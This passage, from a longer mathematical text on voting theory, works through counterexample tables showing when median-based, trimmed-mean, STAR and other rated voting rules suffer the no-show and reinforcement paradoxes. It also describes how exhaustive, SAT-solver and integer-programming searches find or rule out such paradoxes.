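| Chengjiang Li | 11.2 | 10.93 | 11.9 | 11.01 |
| Matthew Savoie | 10.8 | 10.81 | 10.2 | 10.74 |
| Michael Weiss | 11.1 | 10.73 | 11.4 | 10.77 |
| Takeshi Honda | 11.2 | 10.72 | 11.8 | 10.79 |
| Yamato Tamura | 10.8 | 10.64 | 10.2 | 10.58 |

Savoie drops from third to fifth, and Honda rises from fifth to third. Each of the other eight judges, acting alone, could also have obtained their preferred order.

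Under majority judgment, judge 2 could still have achieved the same order by lowering Savoie's mark. But no other judge among the nine could have obtained their complete preferred order. Two could not have improved the result from their point of view, and the other six could have made only partial improvements, such as reversing two neighbouring skaters.

Balinski and Laraki compare methods more generally by counting the voters who could raise a candidate's final grade and those who could lower it, then adding the two numbers. With *n* voters, the worst case is 2*n* for a point-summing method, because everyone may be able to do both. For the median it is *n* + 1. Voters who graded the candidate above the median can only lower it, those below can only raise it, and at most one voter can do both. The worst grade, from which threshold aggregation starts, also scores *n* + 1. A second measure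 is the worst-case probability that someone seeking to bribe a voter finds a useful one. It is 1 for both the worst grade and the average, and about 1/2 for the median.

These measures count how many voters can change a final grade, but not how much they can change it. On a scale from 0 to 10, one voter among a thousand can change a mean by at most 0.01. The same voter usually cannot change a median at all, but can sometimes change it by a lot. In an example from the same article, about half of the judges give a competitor 12 out of 20 and about half give 4. One judge in the middle can then set the majority-grade anywhere from 4 to 12, however large the panel is.

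Nor does the median remove the incentive to exaggerate when voters care about who wins. Pacuit (2012), in the lecture slides for *PHIL 308S*, gives an example with three judges, whose letter grades are replaced here by numbers from 0 to 3:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *z* | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Candidate *z* wins, although judges 1 and 2 both prefer *x*. Judge 1 can make *x* win by lowering *z* to 0, and judge 2 can do so by raising *x* to 3. Balinski and Laraki accept that no method of this kind fully prevents such tactics. They claim that the median gives partial protection, because a voter who wants to reverse the order of two candidates may be able to raise one or lower the other, but never both. In the example, judge 1 cannot raise *x* and judge 2 cannot lower *z*.

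Point-summing methods are vulnerable to exaggeration for the same reason that they avoid the no-show paradox. Each ballot changes the gap between A and B by the difference between the points it gives them. A sincere ballot therefore always moves the gap in the direction the voter wants, and a more extreme ballot moves it further. A median rule limits the effect of exaggeration by ignoring how far a grade lies above or below the median, which is also why the late diners' ballots made restaurant B win.

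## Counterexamples for other graded rules

The theorems about point-summing methods hold only under certain conditions, so they do not settle every case. For a particular rule, a small table of grades is often enough to settle the question. The rules below are all close to score voting or majority judgment, and each has one step that is not additive. In most of the examples, a single voter who prefers A to B joins, and the winner changes from A to B. That voter alone would elect A, so the rule also violates reinforcement in the same example.

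### Between the median and the mean, and beyond

Aubin and colleagues treat each ballot as a point in space, with one coordinate for each candidate, and look for the most central position among the points. That position is like the ballot of an imaginary typical voter, and the candidate with the highest grade on it wins. In the family of rules they study most closely, a candidate's final value is the number *x* that minimises

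|*g*₁ − *x*|ʳ + |*g*₂ − *x*|ʳ + … + |*g*ₙ − *x*|ʳ,

where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the candidate's grades, between 0 and 1, and the exponent *r* is at least 1. An exponent of 1 gives the median and an exponent of 2 gives the mean. As *r* grows without limit, the value approaches the midpoint between the candidate's best and worst grades. Larger exponents give more weight to extreme grades. In the nine-voter example where the median elects candidate 2 and the mean elects candidate 1, an exponent of 4 widens candidate 1's lead to 0.56 against 0.48.

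For these rules with *r* above 1, setting the derivative to zero shows that the final value *x* is the point where the upward pull of the grades above it balances the downward pull of the grades below it. A grade at distance *d* from *x* pulls with strength *d*ʳ⁻¹.

For exponents between 1 and 2, Aubin and colleagues use the three-voter table that also served for the median, with ε a small positive number:

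| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | ε |
| Voter 3 | 0 | ε |

With only voters 1 and 2, candidate 1's value is 0.5 and candidate 2's is (1 + ε)/2, which is slightly higher, so candidate 2 wins. Voter 3 also prefers candidate 2. To find the values after voter 3 joins, let *k* be 2 raised to the power 1/(*r* − 1).

1. Candidate 1 has two grades of 0.5 pulling up and one 0 pulling down, so 2(0.5 − *x*)ʳ⁻¹ = *x*ʳ⁻¹. Taking the root of both sides gives *k*(0.5 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 0.5*k*/(1 + *k*).
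2. Candidate 2 has one 1 pulling up and two grades of ε pulling down, so *k*(*x* − ε) = 1 − *x* and *x* = (1 + *k*ε)/(1 + *k*).
3. Candidate 1 wins if 1 + *k*ε < 0.5*k*, which means ε < 0.5 − 1/*k*.

The bound in step 3 is positive only if *k* is greater than 2, which happens when *r* is less than 2. With *r* = 1.5, *k* is 4 and ε must be below 0.25. If ε is 0.1, candidate 2 leads 0.55 to 0.5 before voter 3 joins. Afterwards, candidate 1 leads 0.4 to 0.28.

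For exponents above 2 the table is different:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0.5 + ε |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0.5 + ε |
| Voter 3 | 0 | ε |

Candidate 2 wins among the first two voters by 0.5 + ε to 0.5, and voter 3 again prefers candidate 2. With all three, candidate 1's balance is *k**x* = 1 − *x*, so the value is 1/(1 + *k*). Candidate 2's balance is *k*(0.5 + ε − *x*) = *x* − ε, which gives ε + 0.5*k*/(1 + *k*). Candidate 1 therefore wins if

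ε < (2 − *k*) / (2(1 + *k*)).

This bound is positive only if *k* is less than 2, which requires *r* to be greater than 2. With *r* = 3, *k* is the square root of 2 and the bound is about 0.121. If ε is 0.05, candidate 2 leads 0.55 to 0.5 with two voters, and candidate 1 leads 0.414 to 0.343 with three. For the midpoint of the best and worst grades, the bound is 0.25.

At *r* = 2 both bounds are zero. A grade's pull then equals its distance from *x*, so *x* is the mean of the grades. With any other exponent, the effect of a new grade depends on how the earlier grades are spread out. In the first table, candidate 2's grades of 1 and 0.1 balance at their midpoint by symmetry. Adding a second 0.1 lowers the mean to 0.4, but with *r* = 1.5 it lowers the value to 0.28, because a grade's pull then grows less than in proportion to its distance. With *r* = 3 the pull grows more than in proportion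 to distance, so in the second table a single 1 with two 0s gives candidate 1 a value above the mean.

The paradox can occur only with more than two grades. If every grade is 0 or 1, then for every exponent above 1 a candidate's value rises with their share of 1s, so all these rules elect the approval winner.

Aubin and colleagues consider both outcomes acceptable, because voter 3's low grades show no real support for candidate 2. But one can turn the scale upside down by replacing each grade *g* with 1 − *g*. The final values turn over too, and the first table becomes this:

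| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value without voter 3, *r* = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Value with voter 3, *r* = 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

Voter 3 now gives the leading candidate the highest grade on the scale, and the candidate loses. Lack of support cannot explain that result.

Exponents between 1 and 2 also lose the median's main advantage, its robustness. Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that could move the result arbitrarily far if the numbers were unbounded. Aubin and colleagues report a breakdown point of 1/2 for an exponent of 1, but only 1/*n*, or one voter out of *n*, for every exponent above 1.

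They also mention a compromise named after the statistician Peter Huber, in which a grade's pull equals its distance, up to a cap. This rule can also fail. With a cap of 0.5 and ε = 0.05 in the first table, candidate 2 leads by 0.525 to 0.5 before voter 3 joins, and candidate 1 leads by 0.333 to 0.3 afterwards. For another class of definitions of the centre, called weighted-mean depths, the most central point is always the average ballot, so the rule is equivalent to score voting and passes both tests.

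### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a candidate's highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme* describes trimmed means as a family that runs from the mean, with nothing dropped, to the median, with nearly everything dropped. It argues against using the median in elections but grants that trimming may suit figure skating, where it removes a corrupt judge's marks.

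Suppose the rule drops one grade at each end, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Grades | Grades kept | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three voters | 7, 7, 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B, three voters | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, four voters | 7, 7, 1, 0 | 7, 1 | 4 |
| B, four voters | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 6 |

The fourth voter gives A a 1 and B a 0, and the winner changes from A to B. The rule drops the 0 because it is B's lowest grade. It keeps the 1 because A already has a 0, which is dropped instead. The 1 then lowers A's average enough for A to lose, while the 0 does not lower B's. Under score voting, a ballot only adds its own grades to the totals, but under trimming it also affects which of the other voters' grades count. Here, the fourth ballot brings one of B's 6s back into the average.

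A counterexample for reinforcement needs at least three voters in the second group, because trimming one grade from each end of a shorter list leaves nothing. Suppose three voters all grade A 1 and B 0, so A wins by 1 to 0. When they join the first three voters, A's grades after trimming are 1, 1, 1 and 7, which average 2.5. B's are 0, 0, 6 and 6, which average 3, so B wins.

The reinforcement paradox can also occur when a rule drops a fixed share of the grades instead of a fixed number. Suppose the rule drops a quarter of the grades at each end and averages the rest. In a district of twelve voters, A gets nine 7s and three 0s, and B gets twelve 6s. A wins with an average of 7 to B's 6. In a district of four voters, everyone grades A 1 and B 0, so A wins there too. The merged electorate has sixteen voters, so the rule drops four grades at each end. A keeps five 7s and three 1s, which average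 4.75. B loses all four of its 0s and wins with an average of 6.

### Other tie-breaks for the median

All highest-median rules fail both tests on long enough scales, but majority judgment passes participation on three grades. That success depends on its tie-break. Fabre (2020), in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median*, proposes three alternatives. Call the voters who grade a candidate above the candidate's own median proponents, and those who grade the candidate below it opponents. Candidates with equal medians are then ordered as follows:

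- Typical judgment uses the share of proponents minus the share of opponents.
- Usual judgment divides that difference by the share of voters who gave the median grade.
- Central judgment compares the relative sizes of the two groups, so that three proponents to one opponent beats four to three.

The choice of rule can change the ranking on real ballots. In the French poll of 2012, Marine Le Pen and Philippe Poutou both had a median of Poor, and majority judgment ranked Le Pen below Poutou, but all three of Fabre's rules rank her above him. The difference between proponents and opponents is −1.5 points for Le Pen and −19.54 for Poutou. Le Pen also stays ahead if this difference is divided by the share of median grades, or if the relative sizes of the two groups are compared. Fabre's software, *Implementation of Voting Rules Electing the Candidate with Highest Median Grade* (2020), includes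 the same poll as sample data.

Typical judgment fails participation even with three grades. Seven voters grade A and B, and an eighth then grades A Neutral and B Bad:

| | Good | Neutral | Bad | Median | Goods minus Bads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seven voters | 4 | 0 | 3 | Good | 1 |
| B, seven voters | 3 | 4 | 0 | Neutral | 3 |
| A, eight voters | 4 | 1 | 3 | Neutral | 1 |
| B, eight voters | 3 | 4 | 1 | Neutral | 2 |

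Before the eighth voter votes, A wins because it has the higher median. The eighth voter prefers A to B and grades A Neutral, which lowers A's median to B's level. The tie is then broken by the difference, and B wins by 2 to 1.

The difference between Goods and Bads is additive across voters, and B led on it from the start. But this difference matters only when the medians are equal, and a ballot that favours A can make them equal. Central judgment fails on the same table, because B's ratio of proponents to opponents, three to one, is higher than A's, four to three. Majority judgment keeps A ahead, because A's four proponents are the largest group.

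With eight voters, A's median is Neutral only because the rule takes the lower of two middle grades. A slightly larger example avoids this. Nine voters give A five Goods and four Bads, and give B four Goods and five Neutrals, so A wins on the median. Two more voters then join and grade A Neutral and B Bad. Both medians are now Neutral, but A has a difference of 1 and B has a difference of 2, so B wins.

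The same eleven voters are also a counterexample to Majority Choice Approval, a three-grade rule that Chris Benham published online by 2004. As Smith's page describes it, if any candidate has Goods from a majority, the candidate with the most Goods wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the most grades of Neutral or better wins. A has Goods from a majority of nine voters but not of all eleven, so B then wins with nine grades of Neutral or better to A's seven. Majority judgment avoids this because it separates candidates by whether they have more Goods than Bads, and a new Neutral cannot change that.

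Usual judgment survives the examples so far. With eight voters, A's difference of 1 divided by one Neutral gives 1, and B's difference of 2 divided by four Neutrals gives 0.5. It needs a table of its own, and twelve voters are enough:

| | Good | Neutral | Bad | Goods minus Bads, divided by Neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, twelve voters | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B, twelve voters | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5/7, or 0.71 |
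| A, thirteen voters | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1/2, or 0.5 |
| B, thirteen voters | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4/7, or 0.57 |

The thirteenth voter grades A Neutral and B Bad, and the winner changes from A to B. All four medians are Neutral if the rule uses the lower middle grade. If it used the upper middle grade, A would have a median of Good among the first twelve voters and would still win.

The reason is easier to see in another description of the same rule, which Smith's page calls graduated majority judgment and credits to Jameson Quinn. Officials first count each candidate's Goods, then add the Neutrals gradually, at a rate that would finish every candidate's Neutrals at the same moment. The first candidate to reach half of the electorate wins. With twelve voters the target is 6, which A reaches on Goods alone. With thirteen the target is 6.5. A needs another half vote from its two Neutrals, which takes 25%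 of the time. B needs one and a half votes from its seven, which takes only 21%, so B reaches the target first. Dividing by each candidate's own number of Neutrals breaks additivity, because a new Neutral for A halves A's score.

The usual judgment also has a link to Aubin and colleagues' family. They suggest breaking ties between medians by using an exponent just above 1. With such an exponent, every grade away from the median pulls with a strength close to 1. If the number of voters is odd, the distance *d* between the final value and the median grade then satisfies, approximately,

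*d*ʳ⁻¹ = (proponents − opponents) / (voters who gave the median grade).

The right-hand side is the usual judgment's score, so the two tie-breaks agree whenever that score separates the candidates.

Fabre recommends the usual judgment partly because it is continuous, so small changes in the shares cause only small changes in a candidate's score. It is also monotonic, so raising a candidate's grade never hurts that candidate. Neither property prevents a voter from getting a worse result by adding a ballot. Fabre also argues that the properties that still set majority judgment apart on a scale of separate grades are "idiosyncratic features rather than universally sought criteria". Participation on three grades is an exception, because it sets majority judgment apart from all three alternatives and many people would want it.

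### STAR voting

STAR stands for Score Then Automatic Runoff. Ballotpedia's *STAR voting* dates the method to 2014 and credits it to the Equal Vote Coalition, an American group that campaigns for voting reform. Voters grade every candidate from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest totals go to a runoff, which uses the same ballots. Each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist the voter graded higher.

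| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 voters | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 voters | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 voters | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, nine voters | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| New voter | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total, ten voters | 28 | 24 | 26 |

With nine voters, A and B reach the runoff. The four voters in the first row prefer B and the other five prefer A, so A wins by 5 to 4. When the new, tenth voter joins and gives A the top grade, the finalists become A and C. The six voters in the first two rows prefer C, so C wins by 6 to 4, and the new voter gets their second choice instead of their favourite.

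Each stage is additive on its own. The new ballot extends A's lead in the totals, and in a runoff between any fixed pair it would add a vote for the finalist the voter prefers. The paradox arises in the choice of finalists, because the new voter's 4 points for C lift C above B, and A then faces a rival who can beat it. If the voter had given C only 1 point, C would have finished with 23, B would have stayed second, and A would have won the runoff by 6 to 4.

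If a second voter cast the same ballot, C would still win by 6 to 5. A third such voter would produce a tie, and a fourth would make A the winner again.

This counterexample needs three candidates, because with only two, both go to the runoff and STAR is an ordinary majority vote, which passes both tests. STAR also lacks independence of other candidates. If B had withdrawn at the start, C would have beaten A by 6 to 3 among the original nine voters, so A won only because B kept C out of the runoff. The general argument that links the two paradoxes relies on independence, but this case does not need it, because the new voter's favourite is A and that voter alone would elect A even with all three candidates standing. The original nine voters also elect A, but all ten together elect C.

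Score voting elects B among the nine voters and A among the ten, so the new voter gains by taking part. *STAR voting*, a page on Warren Smith's website, lists participation and consistency across districts among the properties that score voting loses when a runoff is added.

### Blank grades and Simpson's paradox

Score voting itself fails both tests if voters may leave grades blank and the rule averages only the grades that a candidate receives. Suppose nine voters all give B an 8. One of them gives A a 9, and the other eight leave A blank. A wins with a mean of 9 against 8. A tenth voter then grades A 5 and B 4:

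- A's mean becomes (9 + 5)/2 = 7.
- B's mean becomes (72 + 4)/10 = 7.6.

B wins, although the tenth voter prefers A. That voter's grades lower both means, but A's mean falls more because the 5 is one of only two grades for A, while the 4 is one of ten for B. This is why the proof for means requires complete ballots.

High grades can cause the same problem. In an example from Smith's page, A has a 9, a 0 and four blanks, for a mean of 4.5, while B has six 5s, for a mean of 5. A voter who gives A an 8 and B a 9 raises A's mean to 5.67 and B's only to 5.57, so B loses.

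According to the page, this example assumes there is no quorum, a minimum number of grades that a candidate needs in order to win. A quorum of half the voters would disqualify A in both examples, but it does not remove the paradox. Suppose ten voters all give B an 8, and only five of them grade A, one giving a 9 and four giving an 8. A wins with an average of 8.2 to B's 8. If an eleventh voter gives A a 1 and B a 0, A's average falls to 7 and B's to 7.27, so B wins. A meets the quorum both times, with grades from five of ten voters and then six of eleven.

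The reinforcement version is an instance of Simpson's paradox, a well-known effect in statistics in which one option has the better average in every group but the worse average overall. It arises when the options draw on the groups in different proportions. Take two districts with ten voters each:

| | District 1 | Mean | District 2 | Mean | Mean in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two 9s, eight blanks | 9 | ten 5s | 5 | 68/12, or 5.67 |
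| B | ten 8s | 8 | two 4s, eight blanks | 4 | 88/12, or 7.33 |

A wins in each district but loses when the districts are combined. Voters in district 1 grade generously and supply most of B's grades, while voters in district 2 grade harshly and supply most of A's. Each candidate has twelve grades in total, so an overall quorum would exclude both or neither. Four voters graded both candidates, and all four preferred A.

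Counting every blank as the same fixed grade solves the problem for score voting, because every ballot is then complete. Balinski and Laraki did this in their 2007 Orsay experiment, telling voters that a candidate they left unmarked would get the lowest grade. If a blank is worth 0 in the two-district example, B wins district 1 by 80 points to 18 and A wins district 2 by 50 to 8. The districts no longer agree on a winner, so the reinforcement condition doesn't apply. This rule puts little-known candidates at a disadvantage, since voters may leave them blank because they don't know them rather than because they dislike them.

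Under majority judgment, the same convention can let a blank ballot change the winner. In an example that Smith's page credits to Dan Bishop, three voters give A the grades 9, 6 and 1 and give B the grades 9, 5 and 2. A wins by a median of 6 to 5. A fourth voter comes to the polls for another contest and leaves both candidates blank. If the blanks count as 0, the lower middle grade becomes 1 for A and 2 for B, and B wins. Under score voting, two blanks counted as 0 would not change the totals.

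Aubin and colleagues, by contrast, note that their rules can calculate each candidate's value from only the grades that candidate received. They suggest that politically this "may be more appropriate" than filling in the blanks. Their proof that an exponent of 2 avoids both paradoxes does not carry over to that version, because the proof gives each district the same weight for both candidates.

### The Borda Majority Count

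Zahid and de Swart, in *The Borda Majority Count*, use the same kind of ballot as Balinski and Laraki, on which voters evaluate candidates in a common language. Their rule adds up points instead of using the median, despite the word "majority" in its name. The lowest grade is worth 0 points, the next 1, the next 2, and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The Borda Majority Count is a point-summing method in which higher grades earn more points, and on complete ballots it avoids both the no-show and reinforcement paradoxes. A candidate's points depend on the grade the voter gives them, whereas in Borda's own rule they depend on how many rivals the voter ranks lower. The Borda Majority Count therefore also satisfies independence of other candidates.

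The seven voters in the counterexample to typical judgment give B 10 points and A 8 when Good is worth 2 points and Neutral 1. Each newcomer who grades A Neutral and B Bad adds a point to A and none to B, so, unlike under typical judgment, such voters can never hurt A. One newcomer narrows the gap, a second produces a tie and a third makes A the winner.

The rule is score voting with verbal grades that convert to evenly spaced points. It shares score voting's weaknesses, including the assumption that every step on the scale is worth the same. If it averaged the points and ignored blanks, instead of adding the points, Simpson's paradox would affect it too.

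## How the properties are checked by proof and by computer search

Score voting satisfies both participation and reinforcement when every ballot is complete, but fails both when voters can leave candidates ungraded and the rule averages only the grades each candidate receives. The name "score voting" doesn't specify how blanks are handled. Other unspecified details can also change the result, so anyone testing a rule, by hand or by computer, has to settle them first.

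### What a test has to fix

- The median for an even number of voters. A rule can use the lower middle grade, as majority judgment does, the upper one or their average, and some paradoxes occur under only one of these conventions.
- The tie-break. On three grades, majority judgment passes participation, while typical judgment, which differs only in its tie-break, fails.
- Blank grades. A blank can count as the lowest grade, drop out of the average or make the ballot invalid.
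- The number of joiners. The test can add one voter or several who cast the same ballot.
- Tied winners. If the rule may elect several candidates at once, the test must say how a voter compares one set of winners with another.

The tie-break can affect one test and not the other. Score voting passes participation however it breaks ties. The proof that it passes reinforcement, however, leaves tied candidates tied, and an election for one post has to separate them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 3, the candidate with the higher majority-grade wins if the totals are equal:

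| | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for A | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Grades for B | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Totals for A and B | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 |
| Majority-grades for A and B | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Winner | A | A | B |

This is a reinforcement paradox under a rule that most people would call score voting. Brandt, Matthäus and Saile (2022) point out in *Minimal voting paradoxes* that a badly chosen tie-break can also cause the paradox under plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places. They avoid the problem by considering only elections with a single winner before any tie-break.

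A test that ignores ties and adds only one voter at a time can miss a paradox. Under the earlier rule that gives 0, 2, 1 and 3 points for four ascending grades, a voter who grades A above B gives B at most one point more than A. If A leads by at least one point, one such ballot can at most produce a tie. A program that adds one voter and skips ties would never find a no-show paradox for this rule, however large the electorate, although two such voters can make B win. On ranked ballots, Brandt and colleagues found the paradox for four of their thirteen rules only when they let two like-minded voters abstain.

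*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) defines two versions of participation for rules that allow tied winners, one for optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and one for pessimists, who judge it by its worst. An optimist who grades A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0 would prefer a tie between A and C to a win for B, but a pessimist with the same grades would prefer the win for B. Score voting satisfies both versions, because a voter who joins the election grades every winner after joining at least as high as every winner before.

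### Counterexamples and proofs

To satisfy participation, a voting method must meet the condition for every grading table and every extra ballot. A single table where it fails is enough to refute the claim, and anyone can check that table by recounting. Checking tables one at a time cannot prove the claim, however many pass, because the electorate can be any size.

A trimmed mean shows how late a failure can appear. Suppose a rule drops 5% of a candidate's grades at each end, rounded down to a whole number, and averages the rest. With 19 voters or fewer it drops nothing, so it is the same as score voting and passes every check. With 20 voters it drops one grade at each end:

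| | First 19 voters | Total | Twentieth voter | Grades kept | Mean of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one 10, eighteen 5s | 100 | 5 | eighteen 5s | 5 |
| B | two 6s, seventeen 5s | 97 | 4 | one 6, seventeen 5s | 5.06 |

A wins among the first 19 voters. The twentieth prefers A, but B wins once that voter joins.

A proof has to cover electorates of every size. It usually relies on a quantity that a new ballot can move only in the direction the voter wants. For score voting, this quantity is candidate A's lead over candidate B in total points. For majority judgment with three grades, the proof uses each candidate's numbers of Goods and Bads.

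### An exhaustive search for majority judgment

When a rule fails a property, a systematic search can find the smallest example. Majority judgment satisfies independence of other candidates, so two candidates are enough to test participation. On a scale from 0 to 3, a voter can grade two candidates in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The order of the voters doesn't matter, so there are 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 possible electorates of two voters. Of the 16 ballots a third voter could cast, 12 grade one candidate above the other. This gives 136 × 12 = 1,632 cases. For each case, a program finds the winner with two voters, adds the third ballot and checks whether the winner changes to the candidate the third voter graded lower.

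The search finds a paradox in four cases. This is one of them:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Majority-grade, two voters | Voter 3 | Majority-grade, three voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With two voters, A wins by 1 to 0. When a third voter joins who prefers A and gives it the top grade, B wins by 2 to 1. In the second case, voter 2 gives B a 2 instead of a 3. The other two cases are the same as these with A and B swapped.

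One can confirm the count by hand. If A is ahead and its sorted grades are at least as high as B's in both places, a ballot that prefers A cannot put B ahead. So B's higher grade must be above both of A's grades, and B's lower grade must be below both. Only five pairs of lists fit this description:

| A's grades | B's grades | Third ballots that prefer A but make B win |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | A 3, B 2 |
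| 1, 1 | 3, 0 | A 3, B 2 |
| 2, 1 | 3, 0 | none |
| 2, 2 | 3, 0 | none |
| 2, 2 | 3, 1 | none |

In the first two rows A's grades are equal, so each row corresponds to only one electorate.

The paradox cannot occur with a smaller electorate. If A wins with one voter and the voter who joins also prefers A, both voters grade A above B, and A still wins. The paradox also cannot occur with a shorter scale, because majority judgment with three grades satisfies participation.

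The three-voter example depends on which middle grade the rule uses when the number of voters is even. With only the first two voters, B's middle grades are 0 and 3. A rule that used the upper one, or their average of 1.5, would elect B from the start, so the third voter would not change the winner. Reversing the grading scale produces a similar paradox for the rule that uses the upper middle grade. Two voters both grade A 2, and they grade B 3 and 0, so B wins by 3 to 2. A third voter then grades A 0 and B 1, and A wins by 2 to 1.

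An example must start and end with an odd number of voters to show that the paradox does not depend on the convention. Three initial voters and two joiners are enough. The initial voters grade A at 0, 3 and 3, and all of them grade B at 2. Both joiners grade A at 1 and B at 0.

| Number of voters | A's grades | B's grades | Lower middle | Average of the middle two | Upper middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
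| 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | B wins, 2 to 1 | Tie, 2 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | B wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 2 to 1 |

The convention determines only which of the two joiners changes the result. This is the smallest example of its kind because, with one original voter and two joiners, everyone would prefer A.

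The same kind of search works for reinforcement. With four grades, the three-voter example already violates it, because the third voter alone would elect A. With three grades, the size of the smallest example depends on how the test treats ties. Suppose two voters both grade A Neutral, while one grades B Good and the other grades B Bad. A wins, because B's lower middle grade is Bad. A third voter who grades both candidates Good would produce a tie if voting alone, so the full definition of reinforcement requires A to win among all three. B wins instead, because two of its three grades are Good.

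If both electorates must have a single winner, the smallest example on three grades has five voters:

| | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 Neutral | 2 Good, 1 Neutral | 2 Good, 3 Neutral |
| B | 1 Good, 1 Bad | 2 Good, 1 Bad | 3 Good, 2 Bad |
| Winner | A | A | B |

Four voters are not enough to produce the paradox. If they are split into districts of one and three, it cannot occur because majority judgment with three grades satisfies participation. If they are split into two districts of two, a program can check all 1,035 pairs of districts, and none produces the paradox.

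Such searches are easy to set up because Fabre's R package already computes results for majority judgment, its alternatives and score voting, and only needs to be run in a loop. The first two voters in the four-grade example are a useful check on any such program. A should win if the program uses the lower middle grade, and B should win if it uses the upper middle grade or the average. Testing cases at random is less reliable, since a program that drew evenly from the 1,632 cases would find a paradox only about once in 408 attempts.

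### SAT solvers

Ranked ballots allow 24 orders of four candidates, so listing every case soon becomes impossible. Brandt and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. They applied it to Moulin's theorem that, with four or more candidates, no voting method can satisfy participation and always elect a candidate who beats every rival. The solver led to a proof that needs 12 voters, down from 25 in Moulin's.

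To check whether any rule has both properties, the computer search treats the rule's results as unknowns. For each set of ballots and each candidate, one variable is true exactly when the rule elects that candidate. The conditions are that there is exactly one winner, that a candidate who beats every rival wins, and that no voter gets a worse result by joining.

With seven voters, this already takes more than 400 billion variables, so the work went in stages:

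1. They first considered only rules that depend on the head-to-head margins. For 15 voters this left about 50 million variables and 2 billion conditions, which the solver handled in 50 minutes.
2. When the solver reported that no such rule exists, they used other programs to find a small set of conditions that already contradict one another.
3. The resulting proof for 12 voters used only 10 of the 24 possible orders, and the same four ballots appeared in every electorate. A second search used only these ingredients but dropped the restriction to margins. It gave a proof that covers every rule and is short enough to follow by hand.

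For up to 11 voters and four candidates, the solver instead produced a rule with both properties, as a table with 1,204,215 entries. The exact threshold is therefore 12 voters. If the rule may elect several candidates at once, the threshold is 17 voters for the optimist's version of participation and 14 for the pessimist's.

The method should suit rated ballots even better. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, ranks candidates transitively and satisfies independence depends only on the candidates' lists of grades. With 12 voters and four grades, there are only 455 possible lists, so there are about 207,000 ordered pairs to compare. Twelve voters with ranked ballots can produce more than 10¹⁶ combinations. Each variable would represent the claim that list *L* beats list *M*. Participation would then require that if *L* beats *M* and grade *a* is higher than grade *b*,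 then *M* with *b* added does not beat *L* with *a* added.

A solver could use this to test general claims, such as Balinski's claim that only point-summing methods satisfy independence and avoid the no-show paradox. It would search for a rule that passes participation but lets an indifferent voter reverse the order of two candidates. With three grades, majority judgment is such a rule. If the solver found none on a longer scale, that would rule out such reversals only for the numbers of voters it had covered, and ruling them out for larger electorates would take a separate argument. Moulin's theorem needs no such argument, because a rule for larger electorates must also work for 12 voters, where the contradiction already arises.

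### Integer programming

To find an example of a paradox under a known rule, Brandt and colleagues write the rule and the paradox as linear inequalities in whole numbers, and a solver searches for ballots that satisfy all of them. If there are none, they raise the number of voters or candidates and try again. This method produced smaller examples than Felsenthal's for almost every paradox in his collection. For the no-show paradox under Young's method, a ranked rule, Felsenthal used 49 voters and five candidates, but 11 voters and four candidates are enough.

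On rated ballots, the program for a median rule is small enough to solve by hand. Let *n* be the number of voters before the joiner arrives. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the numbers who grade A at least 1 and at least 2, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the same numbers for B. Suppose the joiner grades A 3 and B 2. For A to win by 1 to 0 beforehand and B to win by 2 to 1 afterwards, four conditions must hold:

- More than half grade A at least 1, so 2*a*₁ > *n*.
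- At most half grade B at least 1, so 2*b*₁ ≤ *n*.
- With the joiner, more than half grade B at least 2, so 2(*b*₂ + 1) > *n* + 1.
- With the joiner, at most half grade A at least 2, so 2(*a*₂ + 1) ≤ *n* + 1.

The second condition means that 2*b*₁ is at most *n*, and the third means that 2*b*₂ is at least *n*. Since *b*₂ cannot exceed *b*₁, both must equal *n*/2. Exactly half of the voters grade B at least 2, and the other half grade B 0. So *n* must be even, and its smallest value is 2. With two voters, the first and last conditions require both to grade A exactly 1, which gives the same two cases as the exhaustive search.

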